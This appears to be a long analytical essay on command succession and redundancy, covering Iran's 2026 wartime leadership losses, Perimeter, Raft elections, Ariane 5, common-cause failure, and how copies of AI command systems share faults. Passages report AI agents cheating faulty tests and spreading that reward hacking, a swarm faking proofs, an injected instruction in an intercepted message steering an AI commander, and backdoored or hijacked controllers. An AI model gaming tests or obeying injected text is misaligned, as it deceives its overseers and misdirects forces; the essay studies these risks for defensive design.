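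Suspending a commander, or removing only some of its powers, does less harm than full removal if the suspicion proves wrong. The Army can suspend an officer before deciding on final relief. With an AI command system, an operator could block strikes at the first sign of trouble and let the software keep routing supplies and collecting reports while someone investigates. If the alarm was false, the force would lose only the strikes it delayed, though those could be the ones it needed most if the enemy was advancing at the time.

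## Handing command to a deputy

Removing a failed commander's authority helps only if someone else can use it. A successor needs authority that the units recognise, current knowledge of the battle, working communications and the ability to do the job. Having only three of these may not be enough. When Kathleen Hicks took over Lloyd Austin's duties in January 2024, she lacked only the knowledge, because nobody told her for nearly two days why she was in charge.

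Gaps in a deputy's knowledge can quickly cause harm. Suppose the northern group commander dies just after sending two of the four bridge teams to a ford. A deputy who has not heard about the move may think the ford is weak, send the other two teams there, and leave the bridge empty.

### Iran's dead commanders and their successors

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say over the armed forces. They also hit a meeting of the Defence Council, killing the defence minister, chief of staff Abdolrahim Mousavi, and Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite force separate from the regular army. Iran had set up the council in August 2025 to speed up wartime decisions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026).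 Meeting in one place may have helped the commanders coordinate, but it also let one attack kill several of them. On 17 March, strikes on a meeting of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, killed its head and his deputy. By early April, about fifty senior officials were dead.

Iran had prepared for such losses. Ynet's *amid threat of US war and protests, Khamenei hands Iran’s reins* relays a report that, before the war, Khamenei had named four layers of successors for the posts he appointed people to. He had also told senior officials to name up to four replacements and had delegated authority to a few aides in case he died or lost contact.

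| Post | Death of the previous holder | Who did the job next | Formal appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | 28 February | An interim council, then Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son | 8 March |
| Commander of the Guards | 28 February | Ahmad Vahidi, from 1 March | 10 August |
| Chief of staff | 28 February | Ali Abdollahi, from March, though accounts differ | 10 August |
| Commander of the Guards' navy | 26 March | Ali Ozmaei, from 4 July | 10 August |
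| Head of the Basij | 17 March | Unclear until Hossein Taeb's appointment | 10 August |

The handover at the Guards was the quickest. State media named Vahidi commander the day after Pakpour's death, according to Iran International's *Iran appoints Ahmad Vahidi as new Revolutionary Guards commander* (2026). He had been Pakpour's deputy since December, as the Stimson Center's *Iran’s Not-So-New Leaders May Strike a Hard Bargain* notes, so he was already familiar with the force and known to its officers.

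It is harder to tell who ran the General Staff. The Institute for the Study of War writes that Abdollahi has commanded it since March, while The Jerusalem Post describes the chief's post as vacant until August. Both could be right if he did the work without the title. He already commanded Khatam al-Anbiya, the headquarters that runs joint operations in wartime. The navy had no publicly known commander for 100 days. Someone presumably gave the navy its orders, but outsiders cannot tell whether that person had a commander's full authority.

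### Fighting on old instructions

Iran also relied on units that could fight without any successor at the top. Under its "mosaic" defence, each of the 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command. According to the Indian research institute CAPSS, each also has its own intelligence staff, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones, and may act on general instructions given in advance.

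Iranian forces kept firing large numbers of missiles and drones after 28 February. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was asked about attacks on Arab states that had acted as intermediaries for Iran. He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following such instructions. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026).

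Araghchi had a motive to blame isolated units, since Oman had been helping Iran negotiate with the United States. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies drew almost the opposite conclusion, that the barrages implied a working command system. The barrages alone cannot show which view is right, because provincial units with their own missiles could have kept firing whether or not the command system worked. The ceasefire of 8 April is better evidence that Tehran could reach most of its forces by then, because units that heard nothing from above would probably have kept firing.

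Instructions given in advance suit local defence better than strikes abroad. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026), Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later commanded the Guards, developed mosaic defence after the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, to fight an American ground invasion from inside Iran's towns. A unit defending its own town can see the enemy and needs little from the capital. A missile crew choosing targets abroad has to know which governments are mediating that week, and instructions written a month earlier may not include that information.

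Isolated units may also attack less effectively. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that decentralised units are harder to find and finish off but will not "achieve critical mass". If ten units each fire 20 missiles at a time of their own choosing, the defenders have to stop 20 at once, rather than the 200 they would face if all ten fired together.

### Why the formal appointments took until August

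On 10 August, decrees in Mojtaba Khamenei's name filled six senior posts. Four are in the table, and the other two went to Kioumars Heydari, as deputy chief of staff, and Mostafa Izadi, as deputy commander of the Guards. Vahidi and Ozmaei had already been leading their forces without a published appointment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran fills senior military posts left vacant after Israeli-US strikes*. The decrees therefore changed less than they seemed to, and Iran did not necessarily lack commanders during the five-month wait.

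Iran gave no official reason for the delay, but safety may have been a factor. In the war of June 2025, Ali Shadmani took over Khatam al-Anbiya after a strike killed its head, and Shadmani died within five days. The newspaper *Kayhan* then wrote that he had a successor whose name it was withholding for security reasons, according to Iran International. But a secret commander has trouble proving to distant units that he is in charge. Secrecy also cannot explain the delay for Vahidi, because state media had named him on 1 March.

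The new leader may also have needed time to establish himself. The Dominican Republic Post's *What's behind Iran's new military appointments and what do they indicate?* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who thinks the appointments were as much about consolidating Mojtaba's authority as about correcting weaknesses the wars had exposed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Vahidi, Taeb and other Guards figures had reportedly pressured the clerics who chose Mojtaba, in some cases by threatening them and their families. If so, the officers helped install the man who later confirmed them. Rules of succession are supposed to prevent this by settling who commands before anyone with troops can influence the choice.

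Mojtaba has also made no public appearances that outsiders can verify, according to Al Majalla's *Iran's new war cabinet is really an old one*, and the Institute for the Study of War could not confirm that he made the appointments himself. Iranian generals may well have better information. But if they too know him mainly through written decrees, whoever controls his office could issue orders in his name, as the Turkish plotters did from inside the General Staff in 2016.

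### What Iran kept and what it lost

Iran kept a government, a recognisable chain of command and the ability to fight. Kamyar Behrang, an Iranian journalist and critic of the government, argues in *Iran’s new command structure is built for the long haul* (Behrang, 2026) that Iran showed real resilience by rebuilding quickly, though the scale of the reorganisation is evidence of how much damage the strikes did.

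The Institute for the Study of War judges that the killings probably made it harder for Iranian forces to respond together, and cites a *New York Times* report from late March that Iran was struggling to coordinate its retaliation. Mojtaba ordered Abdollahi by decree to finish merging the General Staff with Khatam al-Anbiya. The merger should leave fewer offices to consult in an emergency, but it could also make the combined headquarters a more valuable target.

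The loss of experience is less obvious, because the replacements were veterans. Izadi commanded the Guards' ground forces from 1989 to 1992. Taeb had last run the Basij in 2009, and the elder Khamenei dismissed him as the Guards' intelligence chief in 2022, which the institute attributes to incompetence. Al Majalla calls the result "emergency reconstruction through institutional memory". Iran kept its institutional memory better than its current knowledge, since a man who last ran a force 17 years ago has to learn who its officers are. Each promotion also leaves a deputy's post to fill. Vahidi is the third commander of the Guards since June 2025, and the formal appointment of his own deputy took more than five months.

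Restraint is the hardest loss to measure. In June 2025 the analyst Hamidreza Azizi told The National (2025) that the older Guards were ideological but also risk-averse, because they knew the devastation of war. He feared that younger successors would be less willing to negotiate. In 2026, however, the main posts went to the older generation. The Institute for the Study of War still considers the new leaders at least as aggressive as their dead predecessors. Abedi (2026) recounts in *All Mojtaba's men* that President Masoud Pezeshkian reportedly accused Vahidi and Abdollahi of taking military action on their own and undermining ceasefire efforts. By late August, Iranian officials were speaking of pre-emptive strikes on US forces, according to the institute's *Iran Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

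Some of this evidence comes from opponents of the Iranian government. Al Majalla mentions reports that a large majority of Iran's security council, including senior officers, had backed an agreement with Washington. Months of bombing might also have hardened Pakpour and Mousavi if they had lived. The succession probably removed some restraint, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the war.

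### Perimeter, for when no successor survives

Soviet planners developed Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, in case a nuclear strike killed every successor in the normal chain of command. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command and described the system after the Cold War.

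In his account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, which gave a small crew in a deep bunker advance permission to launch. The crew then had to confirm that sensors had detected the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and that the bunker had lost contact with the leadership. If both were true, the crew was to launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

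Perimeter gave its crew communications and the authority to issue only one order, but very little knowledge. The crew could learn that bombs had fallen and that nobody was answering, but not whether a surviving leader was negotiating an end to the war.

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but according to Yarynich, the leadership rejected it. Public accounts do not make clear whether the crew in the bunker had any right to hold back once the conditions were met, or whether they would have obeyed. An officer like Stanislav Petrov might have doubted the sensors, while another might have followed the checklist. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, but outsiders do not know how much its crew decides now.

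Yarynich thought Perimeter made an accidental war less likely. Leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a radar warning was real, because their deaths would not prevent retaliation. This is a good argument for arranging a successor in advance, but it depends on the sensors and crew never mistaking another disaster for an attack.

### How computers elect a leader

Engineers deal with a milder version of succession every day in data centres, where several computers hold copies of the same records and one of them, the leader, decides which changes to make. A widely used method is Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout of Stanford University published in 2014. Suppose five controllers, A to E, use it to direct the northern group's 100 drones:

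1. The leader, D, sends the other controllers regular heartbeats.
2. If a controller hears nothing for a set time, it calls an election and gives it a new number, one higher than the last. The waiting times vary at random, so the controllers rarely all call elections at once.
3. Each controller votes once in each numbered election and rejects any candidate whose records are less up to date than its own.
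4. A candidate with three of the five votes becomes leader.

Three votes are enough because any two groups of three among five controllers share at least one member, who has only one vote. Two candidates therefore cannot both win the same election.

Suppose jamming cuts A, B and C off from D and E. A, B and C stop receiving messages from D and elect A as commander. D is still working and may have received no sign that it has been replaced. If it keeps giving orders, the force has two commanders. A might order its drones to destroy the bridge while D sends vehicles across it.

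D and E therefore have to stand down. One way to ensure this is to require three controllers to record an order before it takes effect, since D can reach only two, counting itself. Another is to give the leader a lease. D might have authority for only ten seconds after it last heard from a majority, while the other controllers wait twelve seconds before choosing a replacement. The two-second gap protects the force only if the clocks run at nearly the same speed. A clock that drifted by a third of a second in 100 hours, like the one in the Patriot battery at Dhahran, would use up the gap in about 25 days unless corrected.

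Standing down can leave the group without a commander even though good controllers remain. If a missile destroys A, B and C, then D and E cannot elect anyone. They cannot promote themselves either, because they cannot tell whether the other three are destroyed or only jammed. The force should spread the five controllers out, because placing three of them in one building would repeat the mistake of the Defence Council meeting.

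Mosaic defence works the opposite way. Forces in an Iranian province that lose contact keep fighting under their own commanders, but they may attack a country that Tehran wants to spare. The designers of an AI chain could let controllers that lost contact with the majority keep defending their drones and routing supplies, but not start new strikes. The force would then be slower to attack when jammed, and an enemy who knew the rule would have a reason to jam it just before advancing.

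An election of this kind also assumes that a faulty controller either goes silent or follows the rules. A hijacked controller could vote for both candidates and send conflicting messages to each side. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem, in which some of the generals are traitors. The usual methods need four controllers to tolerate one hijacking and seven to tolerate two, so a group of five can survive two crashes but only one hijacking. In Raft, voting selects a controller that has sufficiently recent records and that a majority can reach, but it cannot identify the one with the best judgement.

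### Ariane 5 and the backup that failed first

On 4 June 1996 Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, destroying four scientific satellites. The rocket had two identical guidance units that measured its position and movement. One sent data to the flight computer, while the other ran as a backup, ready to take over at once.

An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. This had never caused trouble on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down.

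The backup ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so it had already shut down, a fraction of a second before the main unit, and the flight computer had nothing to switch to. The computer then read the main unit's error data as real flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The rocket turned too sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The designers had programmed each unit to stop whenever it detected an error of this kind. That would have been sensible if a part had broken in one unit, because the other would probably still have worked. The board criticised the designers for concentrating on random faults like a broken part, and said the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of stopping. Nobody had tested the units on the path that Ariane 5 would fly, though one such test would probably have exposed the flaw in both.

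An AI command system with an identical backup could fail in the same way if both copies read the same unusual report.

### When a copy makes the better deputy

A machine copy can take command within seconds, with every order its predecessor recorded. Those records would show that two teams had already left the bridge. Crews can trust the copy immediately if they can check its cryptographic key. The force can also hide the computer it runs on, whereas a general has to meet people. If the hardware survives, engineers can keep starting new copies, but Iran cannot replace experienced generals this way.

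The records can also mislead the replacement, however. Suppose an enemy has hidden an instruction in an intercepted message, and the first copy follows it. The replacement receives the message with the rest of the records and may follow it too. Even a different model could be misled. The operators can restart from records saved before the message arrived, but then the new commander has no record of what has happened since. If they find the message after five hours, they can discard those five hours of records, use them despite not trusting them, or have someone check them item by item.

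A human deputy usually takes longer to assume command than a copy of an AI commander, and will not command quite as his predecessor did. That difference helps if the predecessor's judgement was at fault, but can hurt if it was sound. A copy of a cautious commander is exactly as cautious as the original, while Vahidi may have been less cautious than Pakpour. But the enemy can also use what he learned from fighting the original to predict what the copy will do.

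How often each cause of failure occurs therefore affects which deputy is better. Suppose the group's AI commander fails and the force has a choice between a copy that takes over in a minute and an officer who needs an hour. If the copy repeats the fault, it misdirects the crews for ten hours. These numbers are illustrative, and they count an hour without orders as one unit-hour, the same as an hour under wrong orders:

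| Why the AI commander failed | Unit-hours lost with a copy | Unit-hours lost with an officer |
|---|---|---|
| A missile or power cut destroyed its computer | 1.7 | 100 |
| Its software or records were faulty | 1,000 | 100 |

On these figures, the copy is the better choice only if fewer than about one failure in ten comes from the software or records. That may well be true for a force whose computers are under bombardment, but it may not be for one mainly worried about hackers. The one hour allowed for the officer is also optimistic. If the staff needed 20 hours, a loss of 2,000 unit-hours, the copy would score better even if it repeated the fault, though that score would be misleading if the fault was an order to shell friendly troops.

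The force can use different kinds of deputy for different failures. If a site loses power, a copy elsewhere can take over at once. If the system has been giving strange orders, command should go to an officer, or to different software working from records that someone has checked. The cause is not always clear at first, as Ariane 5's designers found, so the force could also set a rule that if the first copy to take over fails in the same way within a few minutes, the other copies stay off and the officer takes over. That officer needs to have followed the battle from the start, and needs a separate radio link and enough practice working without the software.

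## Calculating how much protection many replaceable units give

A force with many cheap units can replace a crashed drone or a hijacked controller with little loss, as long as units fail separately. If one cause disables many of them at once, spares with the same weakness fail too.

Suppose a force sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. On average 10 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance that more than 20 will fail is less than 1 in 500. A commander who needs 1,000 working drones can send 1,020 and almost always have enough.

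Now suppose that the drones never fail separately, but the software they all run has a fault with a 1% chance of disabling every drone on any mission. The average is still 10 failures per mission, but it now comes from losing all the drones on about one mission in 100 and none on the rest. Sending 1,020 drones, or 10,000, doesn't reduce the chance of losing them all.

Shared failure can be less harmful than independent failure for some purposes. If a mission needs at least 995 of the 1,000 drones, independent failures will ruin it about 93% of the time, while the shared fault will ruin it only 1% of the time. But few military tasks need almost every unit, while almost all need at least some.

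### The beta factor

Most real systems have some failures of each kind. Engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause shared with the other units.

Suppose three controllers are each down 1% of the time, and any one of them can direct the group alone. If they fail independently, all three are down together 0.01³ of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three (a beta of 0.1). Each controller is still down 1% of the time, 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.9% from its own faults. The chance that all three are down is now 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand, which is roughly a thousand times higher than if they failed independently.

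| Beta | Chance that all of three controllers fail | Chance that all of ten controllers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Ten controllers are hardly safer than three unless beta is zero. With a beta of 0.1, total failure is always at least a tenth as likely as the failure of a single controller, however many spares there are. A force that already has three controllers should therefore spend any remaining money on reducing beta.

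The beta factor model is crude. It assumes that every unit in a group fails whenever the common cause occurs, whereas a real cause may disable only some of them, as PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* explains. Analysts must also decide which units belong in one group. Under guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, they look for components that are alike in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Copies of one AI command system are alike in at least the first three.

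Beta also depends on the kind of failure, so a single beta for the whole system would hide differences between them. It may be close to zero for missile strikes on computers in different cities, but it is close to one for a bug in identical programs reading the same data, as when both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed.

### Five commanders in one building or in five places

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose each of five commanders has a 2% chance of dying in an air strike on a given day. If they work in one building, the chance that all five die is one in 50. If they work in five places and the strikes are unrelated, it is about one in 300 million.

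Dispersal raises the chance of losing at least one commander from 2% to 9.6%. A force should accept that risk if its deputies are ready to take over, but one that needs all five commanders might do better to protect a single bunker well.

Separate buildings don't make the deaths fully independent either. A spy in the office that keeps the addresses, or a flaw in the phones that all five carry, could reveal every location at once. If one death in ten came from such a cause, the chance of losing all five would be one in 500. That is a tenth of the chance with a single building, but far higher than the one in 300 million that full independence would give.

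### Programs that people wrote separately

Spare hardware often works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same reasoning does not apply to design faults in software. Engineers have tried to get around this with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer.

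*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

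Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Several students had made the same subtle mistakes, such as checking only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had made several of them.

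Voting would still have been worthwhile. The published counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen versions would fail on at most 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version, which is roughly a nineteenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than six hundredfold.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. But nobody can assume that a more careful project would achieve independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To check that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run one pair for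 more than 100,000 years, or 1,000 pairs for more than a century.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models that different companies train separately can still make the same mistakes, so a force that compares their answers may miss an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A force that picks the best model from each supplier may therefore get less variety than the list of suppliers suggests.

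Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

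independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one, and when they were unanimous they were still wrong 9% of the time.

People did better on this measure. Ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions, which is still far from full independence. The comparison favours people, though, because Kohli drew their answers from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer.

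The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. That is 5.2% of the problems, whereas a calculation from how often each pair of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be from 3% to 8%.

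None of these tests involved military orders, so their percentages are not a sound basis for predicting a battle. But the results do make it unsafe to multiply several models' error rates together as if their mistakes were independent.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A security update can also introduce a shared fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a data file to computers running its software. The file caused the software to read a 21st value when the program had supplied only 20. The software ran in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

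CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to start many of them by hand and delete the file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

As the delay illustrates, a shared failure can also overwhelm a force's repair capacity. Suppose its technicians can restore 40 drones an hour. If 10 drones fail separately, the technicians need a quarter of an hour to restore them, but if all 1,000 fail together, they need 25 hours. A failure that affects a hundred times as many units can therefore also last up to a hundred times as long.

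Apple and Linux computers kept working because the faulty data file was only for Windows. Some customers ran an older version of CrowdStrike's software on important machines as a precaution, but this didn't help because the company sent the file to old and new versions alike. A force that staggers its software updates should check whether maps, threat lists and other data still reach every unit at once.

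CrowdStrike's error was obvious, but an update that made every drone slightly worse at recognising an ambulance would affect as many units and could go unnoticed for weeks.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Units that start out different can also become alike by watching each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six leading models. As in the tests by Ozer and colleagues, each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. Its instructions forbade cheating, but the agent could report the fault.

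In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

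Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

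Having more agents usually protects a force, but it increases the risk of this kind of failure unless the force limits who can see whose work. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of starting a bad practice that then spreads to the rest. The chance that at least one agent starts it is 1% with 10 agents and 63% with 1,000.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The copying was also easy to interrupt. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only written notes from agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the earlier agents had seen an empty record. Replaceability is an advantage here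 because a force can't restart human officers the way it can restart agents.

Agents that object need some power to act. A report by the technology site tbreak describes a swarm of 100 research agents in which one found a way to fake mathematical proofs. The trick spread through a shared library, and the swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested or checked the fakes, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. In a command chain, an agent that finds a false report should at least be able to quarantine it until a person reviews it.

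### Outvoting units that lie

Tolerating *f* hijacked controllers that may lie takes at least 3*f* + 1 controllers in total. A system therefore needs four controllers to tolerate one hijacking, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three.

Suppose ten controllers, three of them liars, vote on whether to move the bridge teams. Three controllers may never answer, so the group can't wait for more than seven votes. But the missing three may be honest controllers that the enemy is jamming, so the seven votes could include all three false ones and only four honest ones. That is still an honest majority. With nine controllers, the group could wait for only six votes, and three of those could be false.

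Digital signatures can relax this rule if every message is sure to arrive within a known time, which nobody can guarantee under jamming. The rule also assumes that honest controllers agree on the right answer, so voting works better for deciding whether headquarters really issued an order than for deciding how many teams to send to the bridge.

Researchers have tested related defences on small robots. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had 24 robots drive around a floor and estimate what share of its tiles were white. The true figure was 25%, but up to nine hostile robots always reported zero. Robots had to spend digital tokens to send a report and earned tokens only if the report was close to the group's estimate, so the hostile robots ran out of tokens. With nine hostile robots, the median error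 stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas without the defence the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of hostile robots. The swarm took longer to agree, however. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) similarly reports that robots training a shared model learned more slowly and less well as the number of hostile robots increased.

The 3*f* + 1 rule allows only seven liars among 24 robots. The swarm tolerated nine because their lies were simple, whereas the rule protects against even the cleverest liars. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* how the token defence fails when robots can join during the mission. When half the original robots were hostile, the swarm settled on a false estimate that honest newcomers could not correct. The defence also rejected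 only values more than 10 points from the group's average, so subtler liars succeeded by reporting values 9 points below it.

Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote to expel suspects instead, and required newcomers to send valid reports before they could vote. In one set of simulations, hostile robots kept joining a swarm of 12 honest robots. When newcomers had to send ten valid reports, the hostile share rose as high as 80% but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. The hostile robots took over when only one report was required. The votes also expelled some honest robots, especially when the false reports were subtle. Tests with eight real robots followed a similar pattern.

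Armies put new officers through a longer probation for much the same reason. Neither kind of probation stops a patient enemy, because a spy or a model with a dormant backdoor will behave well until the vote that matters.

### When one exploit works on every copy

The 3*f* + 1 rule accounts for how many controllers an enemy has taken over, but not for how hard each one was to take over. In the robot experiments, researchers planted hostile robots one by one. An enemy who instead found a flaw in the software that every robot ran could have taken over the whole swarm, leaving no honest majority to vote.

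Suppose an enemy has a 5% chance of being able to hijack any given controller in a group of ten, and needs four to defeat the vote. These numbers are illustrative:

| How the ten controllers can fail | Chance that the enemy gets at least four |
|---|---|
| Each needs a separate, independent attack | 0.1% |
| All ten run one model, and one exploit works on every copy | 5% |
| They run four models, and no exploit works on more than one | 1.4% |
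| They run four models, and half of all exploits work on every model | 2.9% |

If every controller runs the same model, the vote gives no protection against the exploit, and 100 controllers would do no better than ten. A group of ten can survive one exploit only if no more than three controllers run the same model, which requires at least four models. Larger groups also need at least four, because with three models, at least one always has more than *f* copies.

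In the table's last row, four models cut the risk by less than half. That case may be more realistic, since attacks on one language model often work on others. Separate keys for each group can limit how many units an intruder's orders reach, but they don't stop the intruder from using the same exploit on the next group.

Even an exploit that works only once can disable many units. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, point out that if an enemy turned one autonomous weapon against its own side, the army would have to withdraw the entire system to look for the flaw. Hijacking one drone in a fleet of 1,000 could therefore ground the other 999. This is harder to do with people, because an army that catches one traitor can usually keep using its other officers, though Turkey's mass dismissals after the 2016 coup attempt were a near exception.

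### What it costs to make units differ

The obvious remedy is to run different models at different nodes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that writing n independent versions of a program used to cost about n times as much as writing one, but that language models have made it much cheaper. A force would gain less if the same model wrote all the versions. It would also have to test, secure and update every version while in service.

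Using a variety of models can also lower accuracy. Suppose the best model is wrong 1% of the time and the next two are each wrong 3% of the time. If their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, both weaker models will be wrong about 1.2% of the time. Whenever they make the same mistake, they can outvote the best model, so the vote could be less accurate than that model alone. The vote might still be worth having for security, because a hijacker would have to control two models instead of one.

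Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar limit with 15 models. Their main method read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

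*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When the models are often wrong, much of the overlap in their errors occurs by chance, and variety cannot change that part. For two models that are each wrong only 1% of the time, reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint errors from about 37 in 10,000 to 27, though independent models would make only 1. Variety is therefore more useful once each model is good.

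Staggered updates are cheaper. If the force updates its ten groups 12 hours apart and notices a bad update within six hours, the update affects only one group of 100 drones. But if the update fixes a security hole, the last group gets the fix four and a half days after the first, and the enemy may learn about the hole from the update. The force could install urgent fixes faster and accept a higher risk of a shared fault.

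Buying from separate suppliers protects against the bankruptcy, sabotage or bad update of one company. It protects less against problems in anything they share, such as a cloud provider, a software library or poisoned web pages in their training data. Contracts may not reveal these links. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) recommends deliberately putting small stresses on a command system so that it can learn from them. An exercise could do this by cutting off one supplier without warning. If controllers from another supplier also stopped, that would reveal a shared dependency.

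Having a person check orders at every node would bring back the delays that armies bought AI to avoid. If a force issues 1,000 orders a day and an officer spends five minutes checking each, the work takes 83 hours a day and requires more than ten officers on eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 50 orders that could do irreversible harm takes about four hours. But many smaller mistakes in the other 950 orders could then go unchecked by people, and someone would have to identify the 50 correctly.

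### Officers who share the same assumptions

The loss of variety that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn about is a good reason to put people at some nodes, but the people have to think differently from the machines and from each other. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

Armies deliberately make their officers alike. Shared training and doctrine let an officer predict what a neighbouring unit will do when the radio fails. They also give officers the same blind spots, as when the US Army taught its Patriot crews to react fast and trust the system. A single false intelligence report can mislead every officer who reads it, however independent their characters are.

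Israel's intelligence failure in October 1973 was of this kind. Its military intelligence service believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Many senior officers and ministers accepted this, so they explained away the troops gathering on both borders. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The official inquiry recommended that other parts of the government produce their own assessments, which is the human equivalent of using several models.

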